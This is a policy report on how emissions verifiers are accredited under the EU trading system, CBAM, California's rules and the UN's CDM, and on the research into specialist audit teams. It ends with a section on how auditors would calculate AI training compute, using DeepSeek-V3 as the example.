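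According to its *Mandatory GHG Reporting* page, the California Air Resources Board not only requires credentials but also runs a programme to oversee verifiers' performance, and individuals must apply for reaccreditation every three years. The regulator is in a good position to judge that performance because it both accredits the verifiers and receives their verification statements. In the EU, different organisations do these two jobs and have to exchange information.

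The training is a bottleneck. The regulator held courses in November 2020 and February 2024, and plans the next for February 2027. Someone who narrowly missed the 2024 course would wait three years, however competent they were. Places have also been limited, with priority for people such as employees of existing verification firms. An EU verifier, by contrast, can qualify a new auditor as soon as it has trained them and an evaluator has watched them do the job well.

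### Judging performance or checking credentials

The main advantage of credentials is that they are easy to check. The California Air Resources Board's *Application for Accreditation of Verifier of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Data Reports* (2020) has boxes for each kind of experience, beside a statement that the applicant has attached documents to prove it. An official can confirm that someone has worked in the oil industry for two years without knowing much about the industry. The minimum is also the same for every applicant, and a firm short of staff can't lower it.

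But the credentials may not measure the skills the job requires. California counts people who were solely responsible for an emissions inventory as project leaders, so someone who has never supervised a colleague can meet the experience requirement for a lead verifier. So can a lead financial auditor who has never visited a power station. An exam on the reporting rules can show whether a person knows which fuels a company must report, but not whether they would notice an undeclared fuel tank or keep asking about it when the plant manager became irritated. The EU's test for lead auditors is closer to the job, since they must demonstrate that they can lead a verification team.

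Judging performance also makes it easier to introduce new kinds of work. In 2025 the European Commission added rules on verifying reports of the ways flights warm the climate besides emitting carbon dioxide, such as by forming condensation trails. The Commission noted that verifiers would need specific competence criteria, against which accreditation bodies could assess them. Requiring a minimum number of years verifying such reports would have ruled everyone out, because airlines had never had to produce them. California's rule for sector specialists would be easier to meet because it counts any relevant work in the industry, but it still requires an industry where people have already worked.

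The weakness of the EU's approach is that its results depend on who is judging. The regulation doesn't define "sufficiently competent", and Article 36 doesn't require firms to check whether two evaluators watching the same auditor would reach the same conclusion. One firm might pass the engineer who accepted the stock figure, while another might require more training. Both could keep tidy records, and an assessor who saw only those might not notice that the firms had judged the engineer differently.

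A system could combine the two approaches by using an exam to exclude people who don't know the rules, then observing the rest at work. For compute auditors, the exam would be easier to create, although somebody would first have to settle the rules for counting operations. Requiring several years of experience in training large models would be riskier, because only a few companies train models near the EU's threshold, and many of the people who qualified would be current or former employees of the companies they would be checking.

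Observation would also be hard to start because it needs experienced evaluators. In the emissions system, an evaluator must be at least as competent as a lead auditor, and a new firm can usually hire a lead auditor from a competitor. The first compute audit firms would have no experienced lead auditors to hire, and the accreditation body would have no assessors who had seen a compute audit done well. The first evaluators would have to qualify on other evidence, such as experience of auditing data or running large training jobs. If they were wrong about what good work looks like, their mistake could spread, because they would train and approve later auditors.

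## How does accreditation limit which industries a verifier may check?

Article 35 of the European Commission's regulation lets a firm issue a verification report only to an operator whose activity is listed on the firm's accreditation certificate. Article 44 requires the firm to be accredited for the activities it is verifying, so a site that combines several activities appears to need a verifier accredited for all of them. A firm accredited only for paper mills can't verify a refinery until the accreditation body changes its certificate, even if the firm has hired refinery auditors.

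A verifier must be accredited for the relevant industry on the day it issues its report. A firm that loses its accreditation for refineries in February cannot issue a refinery report in March, even if it visited the site the previous November. The refinery would have to find another verifier a few weeks before the deadline.

A firm's scope is much easier to check than its competence. Accreditation bodies must keep a public database that shows what each firm may verify and any penalties imposed on it. By 15 November each year, a firm must tell its accreditation body which verifications it has planned, who is on each team and which part of its scope each job falls under. An official can compare that list with the firm's certificate without knowing the industries involved.

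### The activity groups

In the consolidated text of January 2025, Annex I of the regulation sorts activities into 16 groups.

| Group | Activities |
|---|---|
| 1a | Burning only commercial standard fuels, or burning natural gas in all but the largest plants |
| 1b | Burning any fuel |
| 1c | Fuel suppliers' emissions under the newer trading system |
| 2 | Oil refining |
| 3 | Coke, roasting and sintering of metal ore, iron and steel |
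| 4 | Processing of ferrous and non-ferrous metals, secondary aluminium |
| 5 | Primary aluminium and alumina |
| 6 | Cement clinker, lime, glass, ceramics, mineral wool, gypsum |
| 7 | Pulp, paper and cardboard |
| 8 | Carbon black, ammonia, bulk organic chemicals, hydrogen, soda ash |
| 9 | Nitric acid, adipic acid, glyoxal and glyoxylic acid |
| 10 | Capture and transport of greenhouse gases for storage |
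| 11 | Geological storage of greenhouse gases |
| 12 | Aviation |
| 98 | Data used to set free allowances |
| 99 | Other activities that a member state has added |

Most of these groups follow the boundaries between industries, but the Commission divided some of them on other grounds.

The Commission split combustion into groups 1a and 1b according to how difficult it is to determine the emissions. Commercial standard fuels, such as gas oil and propane, have a nearly constant composition, so an operator can usually multiply the amount burned by a published factor. Coal and waste vary from one delivery to the next, and a large plant must have samples tested in a laboratory. A verifier accredited for group 1a can check a factory that heats its buildings with gas oil, but it needs 1b for a coal-fired power station. A gas-fired plant that emits more than 500,000 tonnes a year also falls under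 1b, even though it burns the same gas as a smaller plant. The Commission gives no reason for this, but the largest plants have to meet stricter monitoring rules, and a 1 per cent error at such a plant amounts to at least 5,000 allowances.

Primary aluminium has its own group because making it can release perfluorocarbons (PFCs), which warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. A primary smelter passes an electric current through cells of alumina dissolved in molten salt. When a cell runs short of alumina, its voltage jumps and it gives off PFCs. The operator estimates these emissions from records such as how often the voltage jumped and for how long. Secondary aluminium is made by melting scrap, which doesn't involve this process, so an auditor who has spent ten years in scrap-melting plants may never have seen a smelter's voltage records. The Commission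 put secondary aluminium in group 4 with other metals.

Similarly, group 9 includes nitric acid production, which releases nitrous oxide, another powerful greenhouse gas. Operators measure it continuously in the chimney. Nitric acid is made from ammonia, often on the same site, but ammonia belongs to group 8. A fertiliser manufacturer that makes both therefore needs a verifier accredited for both groups.

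Group 1c is defined by who reports. The newer trading system covers fuel for buildings, road transport and some smaller industry. Collecting reports from every driver and household would be impractical, so fuel suppliers report instead, starting with emissions from 2025. Under Article 43y, only a firm accredited for group 1c may verify their reports. The chemistry is as simple as in group 1a, but the evidence is different. A supplier that sells diesel to both hauliers and farmers must work out what share went to uses the system covers, so its verifier spends more time on sales and tax records than on meters. In some cases, the verifier may skip the site visit if it can see all the data remotely.

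Group 98 covers a type of data rather than an industry. Many plants receive some free allowances based partly on how much they produce, and they must report the production data used in the calculation. Article 44 requires a firm that verifies these reports to hold group 98 as well as the group for the industry. To check both the emissions and the production data of a cement plant, for instance, a firm needs groups 6 and 98. This meant the Commission did not have to create two versions of every industrial group, one with production data and one without. The rule also assumes that someone who can check production data in one industry can check it in any other industry they know. That seems reasonable for paper and cardboard, but less so for refineries, whose free allowances depend on a special weighting of the plant's different processes.

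Group 99 covers any extra activities that a member state brings into the trading system, and the certificate must describe each activity in detail. Without this group, the Commission would have to amend the annex whenever a country added an activity.

### Adding and removing activities

A firm that wants to enter another industry applies to its accreditation body for an extension of scope. Article 53 requires the body to do whatever is necessary to determine whether the firm is competent in the new activity, but it doesn't list the steps, whereas the regulation prescribes a document review, an office visit and witnessing for a first application. The body can therefore concentrate on what is new. If a verifier of paper mills applies for refineries, its criteria for refinery competence and the people it has assessed against them need close attention, but its rules on conflicts of interest probably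 need little.

The accreditation body's assessment team must also include someone who knows how plants in the relevant scope, such as refineries, monitor their emissions. Finding such a person could be difficult in a small country with no refinery. A member state that finds it uneconomic to provide accreditation can use another country's accreditation body.

A firm can ask to give up part of its scope, and the accreditation body must grant the request. A firm that has lost its only client in an industry might do this to avoid maintaining criteria and trained staff for work it no longer does. When the body narrows a firm's scope as a penalty, it must inform the regulator and the accreditation body in every member state where the firm works. Otherwise, a firm that was no longer allowed to verify refineries in the Netherlands could continue verifying them in Belgium.

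### From factories to imported goods

The EU needed verifiers for foreign factories under its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). The obvious candidates were the firms that already verified European factories, so the EU had to decide whether competence in one set of activities should count towards another.

Under the original 2023 law, anyone accredited for a relevant group in the emissions trading system was automatically an accredited verifier for CBAM. The Commission only had to identify the relevant groups. This would have provided verifiers quickly, without another assessment.

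European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) objected in its *Clarification regarding the accreditation of a conformity assessment body* (2025) that nobody had assessed these firms against CBAM's additional requirements. The new work would not appear in their scope, so accreditation bodies would not monitor it and the firms could not properly claim accreditation for it. EA also argued that only a national accreditation body may grant accreditation, and asked EU legislators to avoid "automatic" or "transferred" accreditation in any law.

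The association has an interest in this, because its members carry out the assessments that the 2023 law would have made unnecessary, but its point about competence doesn't depend on that interest. It went too far in adding that the two systems' verification methods were "not compatible". The European Commission's *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies* (2026) says the CBAM rules follow those of the trading system very closely, and recommends that CBAM verifiers read much of the older guidance. But it also identifies several tasks that a trading system verifier may never have done.

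Under CBAM, the verifier has to judge whether the factory's monitoring plan meets the rules, whereas in the EU a regulator has normally approved the plan before the verifier arrives. The CBAM verifier also has to check precursors, the materials a factory buys in. If a foreign company rolls steel that another company made, the emissions from making the steel count too, and the verifier may have to rely on a report from the steelmaker's verifier.

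CBAM also requires emissions per tonne of each product, whereas a European plant's annual emissions report mainly covers the total. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and makes 50,000 tonnes each of two products. Making the product it sells to the EU causes 60,000 tonnes of emissions, but the factory attributes only 40,000 to it. A verifier who checked only the total would find nothing wrong, because the total is correct. But the importer would declare 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product instead of 1.2, which is a third too low.

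EU legislators dropped automatic recognition in October 2025, about six months after the objection. The explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), the text of the CBAM accreditation rules before they received a number, summarises the change. Accreditation bodies must now consider a firm's existing accreditation when they assess its qualifications, but that accreditation is no longer enough. The Commission did not say whether the objection had prompted the change, but it did consult the accreditation bodies' association and the main association of verifiers about the detailed rules.

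Under those rules, a firm accredited for a corresponding group in the trading system may apply to extend its scope to CBAM. The European Commission said this avoids duplicated procedures while keeping accreditation robust. A firm new to emissions work has to apply from the beginning.

The Commission did keep an automatic transfer for accreditation bodies. A body that has already passed peer evaluation for the trading system is exempt from a new evaluation for CBAM for up to four years. Its assessors must know how to calculate the emissions of imported goods, but during that time experts from other countries don't have to check that they do. The argument against automatically recognizing verifiers applies here too, although an accreditation body's main skill is assessing firms, which probably changes less between the two systems than a verifier's work does.

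### The scopes for imported goods

The annex to the CBAM accreditation rules matches the new groups with existing ones in the trading system. Groups I to VIII cover goods, and each corresponds to groups 1a, 1b and 98, plus any group shown in the table.

| CBAM group | Goods or activity | Corresponding groups in the trading system (for goods, besides 1a, 1b and 98) |
|---|---|---|
| I | Cement, aluminous cement, clinker, calcined clay | 6 |
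| II | Ammonia and hydrogen | 8 |
| III | Nitric acid | 9 |
| IV | Mixed fertilisers and urea | No others |
| V | Crude steel, pig iron, direct reduced iron, sintered ore | 3 |
| VI | Ferro-alloys | 4 |
| VII | Unwrought aluminium | 4 and 5 |
| VIII | Products made of iron, steel or aluminium | 4 |
| L | Carbon capture, use and storage | 10 and 11 |
| LI | Imported electricity | None |
| LII | Indirect emissions | None |

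Group 98 corresponds to all eight groups of goods, probably because verifiers of free-allowance data must already check how a plant divides its emissions among products.

The Commission wanted separate scopes so that accreditation bodies could test firms against criteria specific to each set of goods. European Accreditation's *The EU CBAM and the role of accreditation* gives the same reason. Some CBAM groups are narrower than the trading system's. Group 6 of the trading system covers products ranging from cement to plasterboard, while CBAM's group I covers only cement and closely related materials. If the Commission had treated group 6 as relevant under the 2023 law, a firm that had only verified glassworks would automatically have gained the right to verify foreign cement plants.

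But group VII is broader. It covers unwrought aluminium made from either ore or scrap, which the trading system divides between groups 4 and 5. A firm that has verified only scrap-melting plants could apply for group VII without any experience of PFCs. The accreditation body would have to notice this, perhaps by asking for evidence about both kinds of plant.

The regulation is unclear about whether a firm needs all the corresponding groups or just one before it can apply for an extension. On a literal reading, a firm that verifies only gas boilers, under 1a, might apply to extend its scope to cement. This matters less than it would have under automatic recognition, because a corresponding group now gives a firm only a simpler way to apply, and the accreditation body can still refuse.

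Imported electricity and indirect emissions have no equivalent among the trading system's groups because European factories don't need them checked. Indirect emissions come from generating the electricity that a factory uses, and in the EU the power station reports them and hands in the allowances. For some imported goods, including cement, CBAM counts indirect emissions as part of the product. A firm that verifies imported cement therefore appears to need both group I and group LII, much as a firm in the trading system may need groups 6 and 98.

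For both new subjects, the verification team must include an auditor who can assess whether the evidence meets specific legal criteria. With imported electricity, for example, that auditor might have to examine a contract between the importer and a foreign power station. Accreditation bodies need assessors with the same technical competence, although they have no earlier emissions trading work to learn from.

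### Verifiers for the first CBAM reports

It is unclear how many firms had CBAM accreditation by early December 2026. According to the *Accreditation and Verification* page of Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, the first accreditations were due in the third quarter of 2026, and the Commission was then to publish a list.

Two firms announced their CBAM accreditation in November. On 18 November, Germany's accreditation body accredited the large testing firm TÜV SÜD for a broad range of industries, according to Pollution Online's *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation* (2026), which reproduces a company statement. The Dutch body accredited CARES, a British certifier of reinforcing steel, according to Haas's *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification* (2026).

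CARES could apply because the Commission opened CBAM accreditation to firms outside the EU, partly to increase the number of applicants. In the trading system, only firms established in a member state can apply. *State-of-play CBAM accreditation*, an undated table apparently from mid-2026, covers 28 national accreditation bodies. Of these, 24 had agreed to offer CBAM accreditation and about half were ready to accept applications. Seven had agreed to accredit firms from outside the EU, but only those of Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden were already accepting their applications.

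Some accreditation bodies have arranged help from foreign counterparts, the Dutch body from Turkey's and the Swedish body from Ukraine's. Semenova's *The technical details of SWEDAC’s accreditation of CBAM verifiers have been announced* describes the Ukrainian agency as essentially a subcontractor with no influence on the decisions. The agreement may reduce the Swedish body's workload, but the Swedish body still has to judge every application itself.

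Several organisations expect a shortage of verifiers. *Verification of emission*, a Luxembourg government page on environnement.public.lu, says that the number of verifiers will probably be limited at first and that importers should plan their 2026 costs using default values, which are standard emissions figures that an importer may use instead of a factory's verified ones. SteelOrbis' *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension* reports that EURANIMI, an association of metal importers, thinks there are too few accredited verifiers to finish the work in time. Verification of 2026 emissions can begin only in January 2027, importers must submit their declarations by 30 September, and a factory's first verification requires a site visit.

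EURANIMI wants a later deadline, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. Luxembourg's government has no obvious reason to exaggerate, but it too was making a prediction. GMK Center, a Ukrainian steel research organisation, also lists the limited number of verifiers among the main obstacles, but notes that Italy's accreditation body finds demand hard to forecast. Some factories may skip verification if the default values suit them. A temporary shortage of verifiers in 2027 seems likely, but its size will depend on how many factories ask for one.

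Most of the delay so far seems to come from starting a new system, because accreditation bodies had to train their own staff before they could assess anyone else. Narrow scopes probably aren't the main cause, but they could make the shortage uneven, with plenty of firms accredited for steel and very few for imported electricity.

Demand may also increase, because EU negotiators provisionally agreed in late 2026 to add 417 processed products to CBAM from January 2028 (Silva, 2026, *EU agrees to add 417 downstream products to CBAM scope*). Most of these products contain iron, steel or aluminium, so verifiers that already know those metals would have an advantage. But the manufacturers may buy parts from many suppliers, so verifiers would have more precursors to check.

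### Narrow and broad scopes

How broadly industries are grouped determines who decides whether a firm is ready for a particular industry. A firm accredited for mineral products can move from glass to cement without asking anyone. It must check that it has a competent team before accepting the job, but it makes that judgment itself, even though it has an interest in winning the client. If glass and cement were separate groups, the accreditation body would decide whether the firm was ready.

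An outside decision is more reliable but costs more. Suppose the Commission split group 6 into separate groups for cement, lime, glass, ceramics, mineral wool and gypsum. A firm that wanted to keep verifying all six industries would need separate criteria for each of the four roles in each industry, or 24 sets instead of four. The accreditation body would have to review at least six of the firm's files from these industries in every accreditation cycle, up from at least one, and would need access to people who understood all six. A firm with a single client in mineral wool might decide that accreditation for that industry cost more than the client was worth.

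Splitting the group would also leave operators with fewer firms to choose from. If 12 firms hold group 6 and each has experience in two of the six industries, spread evenly, a cement plant can choose from 12 firms now but could choose from only four after the split. Part of this loss would make little difference, since the other eight firms have no experience of cement. But some of them might have done the job well after hiring an experienced auditor, and the split would make them wait for an extension first. The remaining four would face less competition on price. Each would also need a second lead auditor for cement to keep a client for more than five years, because lead auditors must take a break from a plant.

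However, narrow scopes can sometimes encourage firms to become verifiers. A specialist such as CARES can apply for accreditation in steel without learning about fertilisers. Similarly, Group 1a in the trading system lets a new firm begin with simple boilers and apply for harder work later.

Accreditation bodies can also make a scope flexible, so that a firm can extend its work within agreed limits without applying each time. TÜV SÜD, for example, can add countries under its accreditation after assessing the local requirements, its own expertise and whether the work is practical. This saves time but leaves some of the decision to the firm. Flexibility is easier to justify for another country with similar steelworks than for a new industry, where the firm may not recognise the gaps in its expertise.

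The harm from a shortage depends on what happens when an operator can't find a verifier. CBAM has default values for this case. The EU normally adds a mark-up to keep them high, so that factories have a reason to get their real emissions verified. But according to environnement.public.lu, the EU reduced the mark-up for 2026 and 2027 because of the possible shortage. This protects importers who can't find a verifier, but it also gives factories that could find one less reason to use one. A regulator that chose narrow scopes for a new subject, such as training compute, would need to decide in advance what a developer should do if no eligible auditor were available.

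## Do competence rules and specialist teams make audits better?

The EU's competence rules for verifiers rest on three assumptions: that experts find errors other auditors would miss, that teams act on what their experts find, and that accreditation selects the better experts. There is fairly good evidence that experts notice different problems from other auditors. The evidence on whether teams make good use of their experts is less encouraging, and nobody appears to have tested directly whether accreditation rules select better experts.

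Only a few of the studies deal with emissions. Most of the others concern financial audits, where the experts value assets or interpret tax law instead of checking gas meters, so the results may not fully apply to emissions verifiers.

### What experts notice

The international standard for greenhouse gas assurance (the accountants' term for checking emissions reports) requires accountants and people from other fields to discuss during planning where a report could be materially wrong. Ekasingh (2015), in *Examining the Performance of Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Engagement Teams*, studied this task in a controlled experiment and found that accountants and non-accountants identified different types of risk. For example, an accountant might think of an invoice entered in the wrong year, while an engineer might think of a meter that reads low in hot weather. This is a good reason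 to have both on a team, but the experiment covered only planning, and a team that lists a risk may still fail to find the error.

Knowing the subject isn't enough by itself. *Deakin-AUASB Sustainability Assurance Research Workshop* (Mattocks and Simnett, 2023), a report for Australia's auditing standards board, summarises research in which accountants were better than non-accountants at detecting and preventing errors in sustainability reports. However, the board's later workshop report, *USYD-Deakin-AUASB Sustainability Assurance Research Workshop* (Zhou, Simnett and colleagues, 2025), includes a study by García-Sánchez and colleagues of 604 large companies from 2011 to 2017, which found that quality tended to fall in the first year after a company replaced a non-accounting assurer with an accounting firm. They judged quality by the breadth and depth of the published assurance statement,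 which may be a poor measure of how many errors the assurer found.

Research on financial audits gives some support for spreading expertise through a team. *Reviewing the literature on audit teams* (Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio, 2026) covers 79 studies from 1999 to 2023. Among these, Cahan and colleagues found that knowledge of the client's industry improved audit quality when it was spread throughout the team. This fits the EU's requirement that auditors know the industry themselves rather than rely on one expert for it. Asare and Wright found that auditors performed better when they consulted forensic specialists, who investigate fraud.

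Harding and Trotman found that senior auditors were better at spotting conceptual errors and junior staff at spotting mechanical ones, so a team of only senior auditors might miss some simple mistakes. Of the 79 studies, 35 were experiments, which usually isolate one characteristic of a team. Cameran and colleagues warn that the benefits might not add up if a firm combined all the recommended characteristics.

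Results from real audits are less clear. *Use of specialists on audit engagements* (Hux, 2017) reviewed the research and found that it sometimes, but not always, linked specialists to higher audit quality. *The Role of In-house Tax Experts in Audit Engagements* is a working paper from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator that inspects auditors of listed companies. Its results suggest that more work by tax experts helps auditors identify weaknesses in a client's internal controls, but doesn't fully offset a higher risk of tax misstatements.

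Zimmerman, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, in *Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists*, used the same regulator's inspection records from 2006 to 2018. Inspectors found process deficiencies, or faults in how the auditors had worked, more often in audits that used specialists. The use of specialists was not associated with restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, or with the size of discretionary adjustments to earnings. The share of audits using specialists rose from 50 to 90 per cent over the period, according to Minutti-Meza, in *The determinants and consequences of auditors' use of in-house specialists*, an earlier account of the research. Audits with specialists brought the audit firm higher fees but lower profits.

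This does not mean that specialists make audits worse. Zimmerman and colleagues also found that auditors used specialists more for large clients and complex estimates, which are probably harder to audit. An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Suppose auditors make a serious error in 20 per cent of hard audits without a specialist and 15 per cent with one. In easy audits, the figures are 4 and 3 per cent. Specialists therefore reduce the error rate by a quarter in both. Now suppose auditors use a specialist in 90 out of 100 hard audits and 10 out of 100 easy ones:

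With a specialist: (90 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.03) / 100 = 13.8 per cent

Without a specialist: (10 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.04) / 100 = 5.6 per cent

The audits with specialists have more than twice the error rate of those without, but only because most of them are hard. Researchers can adjust for a client's size and complexity, but only as far as they can measure them.

### How teams use their experts

Ekasingh also compared three ways of organising a mixed team. In nominal teams, people worked separately and the researcher pooled their answers. In interacting teams, members discussed the task, and in review teams, one member reviewed another's work. The nominal and review teams performed about equally well, but the interacting teams gained nothing from their discussion. Ekasingh's explanation is that some knowledge is lost when members have to discuss and reconcile their views.

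Results are more mixed in studies of fraud brainstorming in financial audits, which Cameran and colleagues also review. Chen and colleagues found that nominal teams, whose members work separately and then have their ideas pooled, thought of more distinct fraud risks than interacting teams. Carpenter found that discussion produced fewer ideas but better ones. Junior auditors sometimes keep quiet in discussions because they don't want senior colleagues to judge them. Hoffman and Zimbelman tested a version of having people think alone before they meet, but it was not significantly better than either method by itself.

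Ekasingh, Simnett and Green (2019), in *The Effect of Diversity and the Mediating Role of Elaboration*, asked people who had worked in greenhouse gas assurance teams to look back on the experience. Members did not see their teams as more effective simply because their educational backgrounds were more varied. But members of varied teams were more likely to feel that they had discussed their different views sufficiently, and members who felt this way saw their teams as more effective. These are people's ratings of their own teams, and a team can discuss its work thoroughly, feel satisfied and still miss an error. They also found that members of larger teams were less likely to think they had enough time for discussion, so adding an expert may make sufficient discussion harder as well as adding a fee.

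Auditors may also rely too much on the conclusions of greenhouse gas experts, as Kim, Green and Johnstone (2016) found in *Biased Evidence Processing by Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Teams*. The reviewer's own expertise could strengthen or weaken this bias, according to Hay, Harding and colleagues (2023) in *Comments of the AFAANZ Auditing and Assurance Standards Committee*, a submission by accounting academics to New Zealand's standard setter. Hay and colleagues add that auditors tend to judge an expert's competence by starting from their own knowledge of the subject, and to overestimate the expert's competence. In the earlier cement example, a lead auditor with this bias might accept the chemist's figure of 65 per cent calcium oxide without asking how many samples the chemist had tested.

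But auditors sometimes ignore experts when they should listen. In *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, Griffith (2014) studied how auditors respond when specialists attach caveats to their results. The caveats improved the judgments of auditors who thought the client was less credible. Auditors who trusted the client more discounted the caveats and judged a biased estimate to be more reasonable. A lead auditor could make both mistakes in the same verification by accepting the chemist's number and ignoring the caveats attached to it.

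Boritz, Kochetova and colleagues (2020) interviewed 34 practitioners for *Auditors' and Specialists' Views About the Use of Specialists During an Audit* and found that both auditors and specialists had practical trouble combining their work. Auditors complained that specialists could cause delays, exceed the budget and harm relations with the client, while specialists worried that audit quality would suffer if auditors limited their involvement. The auditors also relied heavily on their firms' quality controls to ensure that specialists were competent. If an emissions verifier evaluates its experts badly, its lead auditors may therefore wrongly assume that someone else has checked the experts' competence.

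An independent reviewer can correct some of these mistakes, but reviewers have biases too. Tan and Jamal found that managers rated memos by outstanding colleagues more favourably when they knew who wrote them. In a small verification firm, the reviewer will usually know the lead auditor's reputation. But hiding the names might not help, because Favere-Marchesi found that reviews improved when reviewers knew the people who prepared the work and discussed it with them face to face.

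### Suspensions under the Clean Development Mechanism

The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave tradable credits to projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. Its Executive Board accredited firms by sector, as the EU does, to check the projects' plans and the reductions they achieved. Between 2008 and 2010, the board suspended three large firms, partly because of problems with staff competence or the review of their work.

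The CDM Executive Board suspended the Norwegian firm DNV in late 2008 after a spot check at its Oslo office. DNV had checked the plans of nearly half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009). The board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* (2008) records that DNV had assigned experts by broad sector, without analysing what competence the technical areas within each sector required. In a sample of five projects, assessors found a lack of evidence that the named sector experts had contributed. They also found no evidence of a technical review for one project, and an unqualified person had approved the work on another. DNV replied that the requirement to analyse technical areas was unclear and that its own procedures didn't require it to document how it chose teams, but this did not satisfy the board.

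The CDM Executive Board discovered the problems at SGS United Kingdom when it noticed that information SGS had submitted about one project was inconsistent, although the board didn't think this had affected the number of credits already issued. The board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* (2009) says that SGS's internal technical review had missed the inconsistencies. SGS had also approved staff for technical areas on "anecdotal" evidence, mainly that they had taken part in earlier audits, when the rules required working experience. SGS promised to reassess all its staff, require experts to have experience outside auditing, and set objective criteria for evaluating everyone's performance, including reviewers'. The board suspended SGS in September 2009 until assessors could confirm on site that it had made the changes.

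The CDM Executive Board suspended TÜV SÜD's industrial services company partly because some staff had qualified for a technical area after three months' work in it, which the board considered too little. The board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* (2010) also gives a reason unrelated to expertise. The firm had given some projects a positive opinion despite its own concerns about whether the emission reductions would have happened without the scheme. Better experts would not have solved this problem, because the firm already had the doubts. The board gave the firm six months to make corrections or lose its accreditation.

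According to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*, the board refused to renew the accreditation of another firm, KEMCO, at the same meeting, partly because of its employees' qualifications. DNV and SGS had regained their accreditation by then, and TÜV NORD had passed a similar spot check. The problem probably extended beyond a few firms, since the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) expressed a "general concern" about whether applicants and accredited firms were complying with the competence requirements.

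Enforcing the rules was disruptive where there were few other verifiers. In late 2008, some sectors had three or fewer accredited verifiers, and the CDM Accreditation Panel said the limited choice had caused significant delays. By September 2009 there were 27 accredited firms, and the panel thought projects would still have enough choice if the board suspended one or two. The board also became more selective. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Modalities of the Suspension* (2012), the board suspended the Japanese firm JACO only in the nine sectors where it couldn't demonstrate its competence, and let it continue in the other six.

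These cases show that an accreditation body can find weaknesses in a firm's competence system and get the firm to promise changes. They are much weaker evidence that the rules led to better experts. Many of the findings concerned missing records, and an expert who leaves no notes may still have done good work. The changes SGS promised were mostly to procedures, forms and staff evaluation. The board's decisions also contain no comparison of how many errors a firm missed before and after its suspension.

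### Comparing firms and testing rules

Comparing specialist firms with others would not isolate the effect of a competence rule. A firm that chooses to specialise in refineries may already have careful managers and clients with tidy records, either of which could explain why it makes fewer errors. A rule that makes every firm employ refinery auditors would not give the other firms those managers or clients, and some might hire the cheapest person who qualified. Specialist firms could also look worse than they are if they attract the hardest clients, as in the example of the hard and easy audits. The EU also has no obvious comparison group, since firms without accreditation can't issue verification reports.

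Comparing audits before and after a country introduces competence rules can also mislead, because the country may make verification compulsory at the same time. An experiment by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Zhou and colleagues, suggests that this can change how auditors work even if their expertise stays the same. It randomly assigned 87 registered greenhouse gas assurers in South Korea to plan site visits under either voluntary or mandatory assurance. The voluntary group planned more work for high-risk clients and less for those with strong internal controls, while the mandatory group planned a lot of work for every client. The clients were hypothetical, and the experiment measured planned effort, not errors found. But if a real law had the same effect, verifiers might find more errors because they spent longer on site, and a researcher could mistakenly credit the competence rules.

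A better test of whether accreditation selects good experts would be to give every applicant the same emissions file with planted errors. If those who qualified found no more errors than those who failed, the assessment would be measuring the wrong things. California's regulator could organise this fairly easily, but in the EU a researcher would need the verification firms' help just to find out who had failed.

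## What must a compute auditor know about how models are trained?

Anyone who tests auditors with planted errors must decide which errors a competent auditor should find. For compute auditors, a good place to start is the calculation they would check. Each number in it comes from a record of the training run, and the auditor has to know what the number means, where to find the record and how it could be wrong.

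### Two ways to calculate training compute

Erben and colleagues give a formula for each of the two methods they propose. The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = accelerators × peak speed × time × utilisation

Accelerators are the chips that did the training. Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second that one chip could perform in the number format the developer used, and time is in seconds. Utilisation, or model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of peak speed that went into the model's necessary arithmetic. It is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or other calculations. Monitoring software often displays a different percentage, also called utilisation, which measures only the share of time a chip was busy. An auditor who put a displayed figure of 98 per cent into the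 formula could get more than double the correct result.

The architecture method starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word.

The factor of six comes from three calculations per active parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model uses the parameter to help predict the next token. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how the error in that prediction depends on the earlier layers of the model, and then how to change the parameter. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the three take six operations. If a developer freezes some parameters, leaving them unchanged while training the rest, the frozen ones do not need the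 last calculation, so their factor is four.

Some engineers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models, counts it as two, to match how chipmakers usually state chip speeds. An auditor who mixed the two conventions would be wrong by a factor of two.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B both date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. But their developers published the parameter counts, token counts and chip hours that the two methods require. It is hard to find a leading model from 2026 with equally complete public figures.

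According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An auditor who used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The correct figure is a third of that threshold.

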